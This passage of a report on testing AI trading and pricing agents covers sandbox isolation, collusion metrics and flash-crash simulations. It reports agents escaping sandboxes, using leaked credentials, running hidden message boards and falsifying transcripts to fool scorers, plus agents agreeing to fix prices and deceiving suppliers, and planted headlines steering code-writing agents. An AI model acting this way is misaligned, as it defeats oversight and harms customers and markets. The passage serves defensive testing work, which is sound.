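The exchange and the ledger should be simulations. Account balances are entries in the tester's own database, and a copy of the payment interface returns realistic confirmations, errors and delays without moving any money. Test accounts at a real exchange or payment company are a poor substitute because the agent needs a connection to an outside system, where a wrong setting might turn a test order into a real one. Invented suppliers need names, account numbers and web domains that belong to nobody. Internet standards reserve certain domain endings for testing, and using one would have prevented the mix-up with the real company in Anthropic's runs.

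Agents should not be able to read live credentials anywhere, including in their prompts, saved memory and old log files. Removing the broker's own credentials isn't enough if the network is open, because agents can use credentials that other people have left exposed online, as OpenAI's agents and Gemini did.

The sandbox should therefore have no outside network access by default. An exception is hard to avoid when the agents use commercial language models, which run on the provider's servers. The tester can send requests to the model through a single gateway that allows no other traffic, and block the agents' own code from reaching the outside network. The tester also has to turn off any web search that the provider builds into the model, since it would connect the agents to the internet. The tester can supply news and prices as recorded copies.

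OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The test should therefore run on machines with no connection to the broker's payment and customer systems, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox still finds nothing of value.

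Each agent also needs its own account, credential and storage, so that it cannot spend another agent's money and the tester can trace every action to one agent. Shared services are the weak point, as the software store at OpenAI showed, so the tester should list every place where one agent can write and another can read. In a payment network these include the reference line of a transfer, the free text on an invoice and the name on an account. Some have to stay in the test network because the live system has them, but the tester should treat them as message channels. The same problem will return after launch. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that email, Slack and shared documents could link personal agents as the software store linked OpenAI's, letting a worm (a self-spreading attack) pass between them.

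The message log has to be complete, and the agents must not be able to alter it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. More skilful falsification could have gone unnoticed. In a financial sandbox, the exchange, the ledger and the message service can each keep a separate log outside the agents' reach. If the exchange filled an order that is missing from the agent's transcript, the tester knows something is wrong. The tester should also copy the logs before resetting anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July after an outage, it cleared an earlier message board without realising what the board meant.

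Somebody has to watch the log during the run. OpenAI used software to monitor agents' reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. The company estimates, with hindsight, that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July.

Someone who built neither the test nor its environment should check the isolation before the run. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that several leading developers trusted the same firm, so a vendor's assurance cannot replace the check. The checker works from inside an agent's machine, with the agent's permissions, and tries to reach an outside address, another agent's files and the broker's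 own network. Watching the agents behave well cannot replace the check either, because break-ins can be rare. They occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and at that rate a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The check has to be repeated whenever the software, the model or the vendor changes.

Finally, the test needs a named person who can stop it. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of either. They let testing resume, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and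 who can approve a restart. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

At a broker, the person with this power should not be on the team that wants to launch the product. Thirty minutes is also a long time for a network of agents, so software should automatically halt the run at any attempt to connect to the outside, and only the restart should require a person.

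### What isolation costs

A tighter sandbox is safer but less like the real market. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, and AISI is building finer network controls in the hope of keeping some realism and some safety. A financial tester has an easier choice than either organization because an exchange's matching rules and a bank's ledger are ordinary software that can be copied closely, while a cybersecurity tester has to imitate much of the internet. But no copy reproduces the reactions of outside traders and other firms' agents, which limits how far the results apply to the real market.

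Agents may also act differently if they conclude that the market is fake, but telling them it is fake is risky too. Anthropic's prompts told its models this, and the models then attacked real companies as though they were part of the test. It is safer to tell an agent which accounts and systems it may use, because that instruction remains correct if the boundary fails. Anthropic thinks such clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. They would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

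Testers who need more realism can usually get it from a one-way feed of live prices into the test network. If one part of the test needs an outbound connection, they can run that part separately, with as few agents as possible and no payment tools.

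## Testing for price-fixing

If the pricing agents of the broker's suppliers keep prices high together, a customer's agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still overpay. The tester therefore measures how far the suppliers' profits exceed the competitive level, then tries to find out what keeps them high.

### The collusion index

The usual measure places the sellers' profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

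collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each supplier would earn $100 a day if each set the price that was best for it given the others' prices, and $180 if they all set prices as a single firm. If they each earn $156, the index is (156 − 100) ÷ (180 − 100) = 0.70. An index of 0 means competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel, in which suppliers restrain competition and share what a monopolist would earn. A negative index means the suppliers earn less than under competition, for example in a price war.

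Both benchmarks are estimates in a real market, but the tester can calculate them exactly in a sandbox because the tester set the simulation's costs and demand.

Researchers also report prices instead of profits, which can make the same result look quite different. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers whose product costs $1, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Two language-model agents settled at $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and 73% of the way from there to the monopoly price. The collusion index, calculated from profits using the study's demand formula, is about 0.9, because profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level.

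High prices can even come with low profits. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested a very small model that charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. The model was bad at selling, but an index based on prices alone would have made it look like an extreme case of collusion.

### High prices without a word exchanged

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simulated sellers can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. When Tran and Yu reran the pricing game, the Q-learning sellers reached a profit index of 0.86.

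In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2025) also found high prices among language-model sellers. Prompt wording affected how high the prices were, but they stayed above the competitive level. The models tested were from the time of GPT-4, and not all newer models repeat the result. Under the same protocol, Tran and Yu found that two open models from OpenAI priced close to the competitive level, while GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

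Economic theory explains why a seller might hold back from undercutting. Undercutting brings in extra profit now, but it may end the high prices for good. Let N be a seller's profit per period under competition, C its profit while both sellers keep the price high, and D its profit in the period when it undercuts. The seller also has a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, the high price lasts only if every seller's discount factor is at least

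(D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ × (C − N))

where ρ is the chance that the rival notices the undercutting. With N = $100, C = $180 and D = $240, a rival that always notices gives 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. If the rival notices only one time in four, the threshold rises to 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Impatient sellers and sellers who cannot see each other's prices should therefore find it harder to collude.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with a mid-sized open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They set each agent's patience by stating in its prompt how much to value future profit. The agents had to learn demand from their own sales. The researchers ran each setting ten times, with up to 1,000 periods per run.

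| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Only one agent sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
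| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Most kinds of difference between the sellers lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, although they took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two equal agents. A broker therefore can't assume that suppliers with different models will compete.

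Collusion weakened as more sellers joined, but five agents still priced above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes larger groups look closer to competitive pricing than they were. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and solving the study's demand formula for five sellers gives about $1.31. Five agents at $1.51 were therefore about 15% above the competitive level, and four agents were about 23% above it. The five never settled on a common price, so $1.51 is the lowest of their final prices.

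How a firm connects the model to its prices can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices close to cost. Prices ended near cost in 25 of 28 pairings among seven conventional algorithms, though some pairings took millions of periods to get there.

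Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a new price every period and read the full record of past prices, including the rival's. Prices fell towards cost when the model chose probabilities for the possible prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of its own profits. When Bichler and colleagues paired the two set-ups, one agent sometimes posted a high price as an anchor and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent then occasionally cut its price to win back sales, and both agents' prices stayed above cost. A test of the suppliers' agents should therefore match how often they will reprice and what data they will see in deployment.

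### Forcing one seller to cheat

These prices don't show how a seller would respond if a rival undercut it. Tran and Yu count a high price as collusion only if the sellers punish undercutting, a narrower definition than the one used so far. They test for punishment by forcing one seller to undercut.

Testers pause a simulated market and copy it, including every agent's history and notes and all future random draws. In the copy, software replaces one seller's price with a lower one for one period, and both markets then continue. Suppose two sellers charge $1.81 and the software lowers one price to $1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next period of the copy and $1.81 in the original.

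The tester then measures how much of the price cut the rival matches and whether the cut was profitable. A partial match is weak evidence of price-fixing, because a seller that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut anyway. If the rival matches more than that, and the seller that cut its price earns less than it would have without the cut, the sellers are enforcing the high price.

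The most useful demonstration comes from Tran and Yu, who trained a very small language model by rewarding it for its profits against a scripted rival. In some training runs the rival copied the agent's last price, and in others it kept undercutting the agent. When agents from either kind of training later played copies of themselves, they charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. An observer could not have told from the prices which kind of rival a pair had trained against.

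The two kinds of agent responded differently when one seller was forced to cut its price by 10%. The agents trained against the copying rival did not react, so the cut earned the cheating seller an extra 39% of a period's competitive profit. These agents had learned not to undercut, but not to punish a seller that did. In the main example of an agent trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut in full and the cheating seller lost 18%. This punishment was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and it appeared in only four of nine training runs.

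Tran and Yu also tested nine pricing agents that they had prompted but not trained, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of it. Many of the other agents seemed to pick prices that looked reasonable as numbers. Multiplying every cost and price by ten leaves the market the same, like quoting in cents instead of dollars, so the index should not change. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, it changed for six of seven agents.

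The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and some open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 ever retaliated. Similar remarks by the agents in Keppo and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence that those agents would have retaliated.

Keppo and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that high prices harm customers whatever process produces them and that nobody can verify how human executives reason either. That is a good reason to measure prices and profits first, but the cause still matters when the tester chooses a remedy. Hiding rivals' prices from the agents may break up an enforced cartel, because the sellers could no longer see who had undercut the others. It would do little about an agent that misreads its market. Correcting that takes a better prompt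 or a different model.

Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as proof that language models cannot collude. They trained only small models and used simple markets with a limited set of prompts.

### Traders who hold back

Collusion works differently in share trading, where traders profit by jointly trading less. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying it, but each purchase pushes the price up and reduces the profit on the rest. Two informed traders who compete buy more than the amount that would maximise their combined profit. In the textbook market that Tran and Yu use, members of a two-trader cartel would place orders about a quarter smaller than competing traders and earn 12.5% more.

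Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found two ways that Q-learning traders can end up limiting their trading. One is through the threat of punishment. Each trader keeps its orders small, and if the price suggests that one of them has traded too aggressively, the others do the same and the profits disappear. This happens when there is little random trading by other market participants, because only then can the traders tell from an unusual price that one of them has traded too aggressively.

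The other is a learning bias that all the traders share, and it arises when random trading is heavy. A large order that is profitable on average can still lose money through bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so later results never correct the estimate. If every trader learns this way, they all settle on small orders without any threats.

Tran and Yu's forced deviations only partly fit this account. In their noisier market, the Q-learning traders limited their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but when one traded more aggressively, its rivals did not react and the deviation was profitable. In a market with little noise, the rivals did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. Correcting how the algorithm learned from orders it had not placed removed the bias.

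Language-model traders that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train earned no more than the competitive profit, and none punished other traders unless told to. This is somewhat reassuring for the broker's share-trading agents. The broker should still test them with both light and heavy random trading, particularly if the agents adjust their strategies to their own past results.

### When sellers can talk

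A message channel lets sellers explicitly offer to collude. Agrawal and colleagues concluded from their double auction that direct messages between sellers make collusion more likely, although the rise in the average trade price, from $87.71 to $90.52, was uncertain.

Whether these prices suggest collusion depends on which price is treated as competitive. If the competitive price is $90 and the highest that buyers would accept is $100, a price-based index rises from −0.23 to 0.05 when the sellers can talk. Messages would then have raised prices from below the competitive level to just above it. But $80 would also have cleared that market. With $80 as the competitive price, the index rises from 0.39 to 0.53, which looks like collusion with or without messages.

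The clearest examples of agreements between agents come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco. The models wrote to one another under human names. According to Inc. Russia, they knew they were in a simulation and that the other operators were AI systems. They could complain to management, which never intervened.

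All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for their drinks. In the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus moved to $2.14 the next day. Sol then asked the management to penalise Opus.

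Opus proposed or joined such schemes in all six runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing Andon Labs' post, reports that Opus also broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

The models plainly agreed to fix prices, but they could not rely on one another to keep to the agreement. The 11 broken agreements should not be taken as a sign that Opus is competitive by nature, since in each case the models had first agreed to fix prices.

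The breakdown also did little for customers. Once Opus had matched Sol, both machines charged $2.14, one cent below the agreed floor and still 43% above what the bottle had cost. A tester would have to calculate the competitive price for that street to know whether $2.14 was too high. Opus's response also does not prove that it was enforcing the agreement, because a seller that had lost all its customers would cut its price anyway.

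Results vary a good deal between models. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding, although all three deceived suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Four clean games are weak evidence that these models don't collude, because by the formula for clean runs, models that collude in half of all games could still have produced them.

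### Running the test

For the broker's suppliers, the test might go as follows:

1. Calculate the competitive and the monopoly profit for the simulated market, and recalculate both whenever the number of sellers changes.
2. Run the expected set-up until prices settle, leave out the opening rounds, and compute the index for each run.
3. Change the communication. Run the market with no channel, with a public one and with private messages, on paired seeds.
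4. Change the number of sellers, from two up to at least five.
5. Change the model mix. Include a market in which every supplier uses the same model, and one in which a conventional pricing algorithm replaces an agent.
6. Change the prompt wording. Try several versions of the same instruction, then longer and shorter profit horizons, then an explicit ban on coordinating prices.
7. Multiply all costs and prices by ten. If the index moves, the agents are at least partly reacting to the numbers themselves.
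8. In every setting where the index stays high, copy the market and force one seller to cut its price for one period. Try cuts of 5%, 10% and 20%, follow prices for at least eight periods, and repeat the exercise with each seller in turn.

The last step needs a control because two copies of a market can diverge by chance. When Tran and Yu ran copies without any forced cut, models run on the researchers' own machines gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, while models accessed through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23% to 45%. A tester who uses a commercial model should therefore run some copies without the cut, to measure how much prices differ by chance, and expect to need many more copies.

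A one-period price cut can also miss sellers that punish only repeated undercutting. If no seller responds to a single cut, the tester can keep the price low for several periods and see whether any respond then.

The test should include the ban on coordination because it may work. Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But Opus 5 kept proposing deals even after identifying the legal problem unprompted, so a broker should not rely on the instruction until it has seen how the agents behave under pressure to make a profit.

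### High prices and unlawful agreement

A high index measures harm to buyers but does not prove that anyone broke the law. The Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Sellers who watch the market and independently decide to charge a high price have not necessarily agreed to anything. US courts do not accept parallel prices alone as proof of an agreement.

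A seller that punishes undercutting may still be acting alone. Tran and Yu's trained agents learned to match a scripted opponent's price cuts before they were paired with copies of themselves and kept prices high. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover this kind of tacit collusion. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal meaning.

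The vending-machine messages would be more serious between real firms. One seller proposed a minimum price and its competitors accepted. In US law such an agreement is unlawful even if somebody breaks it the same day, so Sol's one-cent cut would be no defence. It is less clear how a court would treat an agreement that software made without any person knowing. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Department of Justice official who has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

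A tester who finds messages like these should preserve the complete log and give it to a lawyer, regardless of the index value. The tester should also find out where each supplier's agent gets its data, because agents that never message each other could still use each other's private prices through a shared pricing service. Keppo and colleagues note that the Justice Department targeted information sharing between competitors in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

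## Testing for herding and market crashes

The broker's share-trading agents need a separate test that measures how many of them sell at once and how fast. Price-fixing builds up over many rounds and is profitable for the agents that take part, whereas a crash can be over in minutes and usually loses money for the owners of the agents that cause it. The best-documented crash of this kind happened long before language models could trade.

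### The Flash Crash of 2010

By mid-afternoon on 6 May 2010, traders in US markets were nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers already had trouble finding buyers. The crash that followed had no single cause, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The CFTC investigated the crash jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* came out that September.

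At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The computer program that placed the orders was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's total market volume, whatever the price.

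This rule treats volume as a sign of demand, but volume can rise when demand doesn't. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells about 900 in the next. If the firms that buy them resell them to one another several times, volume may rise to 20,000 without any new investors, and the program then sells 1,800. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

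The reselling came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The index fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

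At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, to keep a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price down further. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08. At its lowest, the S&P 500 was down 8.58% for the day, and about half of that fall had come since 2:40, according to preliminary SEC figures (2010).

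Prices of some individual shares moved even further, with more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities going through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading records of every account in the E-mini. The high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern while prices fell. Together, they and the other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They could not absorb an order of that size, and testing their programs on a normal day would not have revealed this. A tester should therefore start some of the simulated shocks in a market that is already short of buyers.

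### Why adding agents does not cancel errors

Language-model agents may share a model, a prompt and a news feed, so they are more likely to err in the same direction than the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash, which came from many firms with different strategies. Ross and colleagues measured this tendency.

Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always move together. The average error is the sum of all N errors divided by N. The variance of that sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

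variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the term divided by N shrinks, but ρσ², which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, stays the same.

The measured error variance was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of 0.010 that averaging more agents cannot reduce. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between agents' errors. For eight agents, the variance of the average error is 0.011 ÷ 8 + 0.010 = 0.0114. Eight independent agents would have a variance of 0.021 ÷ 8 = 0.0026, less than a quarter of that. Increasing the number of correlated agents from eight to 400 only lowers the variance to 0.0100.

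The estimate comes from seven models that each traded in the same 64 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part explained by the gap between price and value, and treated the rest as error.

That definition of error is broad, since it also counts a sensible reaction to an analyst's view. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, so agreement between single decisions by live agents should be lower than 0.48. But the broker's customers will run thousands of copies of just two models, and copies of one model have more in common than seven different models do.

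Ross and colleagues also checked the formula by drawing random groups of two to eight models, with repeats allowed. This check adds little because duplicates agree perfectly on averaged answers, and a group of eight drawn from seven models always contains a duplicate. The procedure would therefore show a floor of 0.021 ÷ 7 = 0.003 even for seven models with nothing in common.

### Do better models agree more?

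Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, those with higher scores on general ability had more strongly correlated errors. The link was statistically significant for two measures of ability, MMLU-Pro (an exam of knowledge and reasoning) and the Chatbot Arena rating (based on people's votes between answers). Having the same developer made no significant difference. If this holds, splitting customers between two leading suppliers protects the market less than the broker might hope.

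The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would, because each model appears in six of them. One erratic model can lower six correlations at once and create much of the trend, yet the significance test treats the pairs as independent. The two measures of capability also rank the models differently. Of the eight models in the study's appendix, GPT-5.4 nano ranks third on the Arena rating but second from last on MMLU-Pro. Several newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study. The link between capability and correlation is plausible, and a broker can easily check it by giving its own two models the same few hundred market scenarios and correlating their orders.

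Ross and colleagues also suggest that part of the error agents share comes from their model family and disappears between agents of different families. They attribute another part to the agents' surroundings, which affect every agent whatever its model. In their simulated market, this second part arose mainly because all agents started with the same cash and shares, so they ran into their limits at about the same time. Testers should vary the agents' holdings, because identical holdings build some herding into the market.

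### Accurate and false information

Agreement among agents helps when they are right. In a 100-round market, Ross and colleagues raised the fundamental value from $100 to $120 in round 33 and cut it to $90 in round 66. As they replaced more of the noise traders with language-model agents, tracking error fell steadily for all three models they tried.

When only language-model agents traded, the error ranged from $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini placed the largest orders for each dollar of mispricing and Sonnet the smallest, so a more aggressive model did better here than a more capable one. The agents had an easy standard to beat because each received a rough estimate of the true value, while the noise traders ignored it.

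The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary. Each round included eight comments saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower one. Tracking error then grew as the agents' share of the market rose, reaching five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with accurate estimates and neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet.

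The agents were partly following an instruction, and the size of the lie determines much of the size of the error. Someone who believed the comments would value a $120 share at about $92 to $96, or $24 to $28 too low. Because the price rule divides by the number of agents, one deceived agent trading alone would also move the price as far as a hundred would. The experiment therefore shows that these models act on a unanimous story, but it doesn't isolate the effect of many agents acting on it together. A tester could isolate that effect by telling half of the agents that the estimate is too high and the other half that it is too low, which would remove the shared direction of the misinformation without changing the amount.

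The experiments used five seeds per setting for accurate information and three for the false commentary, too few to show how often a market would go badly wrong.

### What published trading agents lack

The simulated crash described at the start of this report is part of a larger study by Wang and Saxena, who first examined which safeguards designers had built into their trading agents. They selected 15 complete designs from 127 candidate papers, and two reviewers rated each design on nine points, using a scheme called FARSIGHT. Five of the points concern attacks, and the other four concern noticing a crash early, reacting fast, containing losses and recovering afterwards.

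No design earned full credit on any of the four crash points, and designs received no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. That wait can be long, since TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. No paper describes a design that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source. Security ratings were a little better, but only designs that left out the feature an attacker would use earned full credit.

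A paper's description of its safeguards may not match its software, so Wang and Saxena also audited the code of the seven designs that had published it. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's release contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. ContestTrade runs code written by the model directly on the operator's machine, so a planted headline could lead the model to write malicious code that then runs there.

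None of the seven releases can place an order either, as they are research prototypes. The missing limits are therefore less alarming in the code as published, but anyone who connects it to a brokerage account would be trading without them. The audit relied on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had already seen the reviewers' ratings of the papers and may have been biased towards them. Paper and code ratings matched in 39 of 63 cases. The code got the better rating in 21 of the other 24, in ten of them mainly because it has no way to trade.

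### How three models react to news

Wang and Saxena then measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade a single holding. They created 108 situations by combining nine recent price changes, two headline conditions (the false accounting investigation or no news), two positions (just bought or 3% down) and three stocks. Each model answered three times per situation, giving 324 decisions per model.

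As described earlier, all three models usually sold everything when they saw the headline. Without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a crash by selling on news but won't deepen one by selling as prices fall, while a model like DeepSeek can do both.

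The models' responses to four real hoaxes varied more. Every model sold in every case in response to the forged press release that cost Emulex, a technology company, $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 90% of cases in response to a 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on these two items, and its stated reason was nearly always that the news needed confirmation. In response to a fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

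When the Associated Press tweet included Barack Obama's name, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and usually identified the 2013 hack. When Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently matched the tweet to a known event rather than evaluating the claim. Testers should therefore write new false headlines, because famous ones may make a model look more careful than it is.

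### How many agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena turned these measured decisions into probabilities and had up to 800 agents trade in a market according to them. They ran each setting on 50 paired seeds and counted a flash crash when the price fell at least 5% below the true value of $100.

The arithmetic from the start of the report gives a first estimate of the threshold. The 400 agents sell 500 shares a second, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of mispricing, so buying matches selling once the price has fallen by 500 ÷ 80 = $6.25. The table repeats this calculation for smaller groups and adds the simulated crash rates for DeepSeek agents.

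| Agents | Shares sold per second | Fall at which buying matches selling | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | $1.56 | 2% |
| 150 | 188 | $2.34 | 30% |
| 200 | 250 | $3.13 | 92% |
| 300 | 375 | $4.69 | 100% |
| 400 | 500 | $6.25 | 100% |

By this arithmetic, a $5 fall takes 320 sellers, but 200 agents were nearly always enough. Most of the difference comes from thinning liquidity, because each share sold moves the price further once trading becomes volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed this effect, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did, as the arithmetic predicts. A tester's assumption about how buyers behave in a panic can therefore change the number of agents needed to cause a crash by more than a third.

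An attacker could profit without touching a single agent, by selling borrowed shares, posting the headline and buying the shares back after the fall.

### Making an outside shock worse

The agents can also amplify a shock they didn't cause. One test used the ordinary large sale from the start of the report, 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% without agents. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same sale led to a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents sold once their holdings were losing money.

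A larger shock imitated the 2010 flash crash by selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. Dividing 733 by 80 gives a fall of $9.17, almost exactly the 9.2% in the simulation. The price fell 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Faster decisions deepened the fall, which reached 35.9% when 400 agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240.

Luna agents added nothing to either shock. Gemini agents added less than DeepSeek agents did, but the Gemini figures are uncertain because each probability is estimated from only nine answers and Gemini seldom sold on price alone. When Wang and Saxena randomly resampled those nine answers, the share of ordinary sales that 800 Gemini agents turned into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. For 400 DeepSeek agents in the larger shock, the same resampling gave price falls of 15.8% to 18.1%.

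### The exchange's own pause

US exchanges have a circuit breaker for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. In the version for large stocks that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered three models with 200 and 400 agents each. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute window then covers one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96, so the average is $96.80. The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, and the price has not reached it. A sudden drop to $92 would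 have hit the limit at once.

The rule still reduced the price drops. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the headline lowered the price by 8.2% with the rule and 9.6% without it. In the larger outside shock, trading did pause, twice per run on average, and the price fell 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

On 24 August 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down pauses affected exchange-traded funds, and funds with low trading volume had more pauses than heavily traded ones, according to the SEC's *DERA memo on a Cornerstone August 24 LULD analysis*. The simulated share is also thinly traded, but its 5% limit is meant for large stocks. The broker should enter the actual limits for each share its customers hold before concluding whether the exchange would step in.

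### What stopped the crashes

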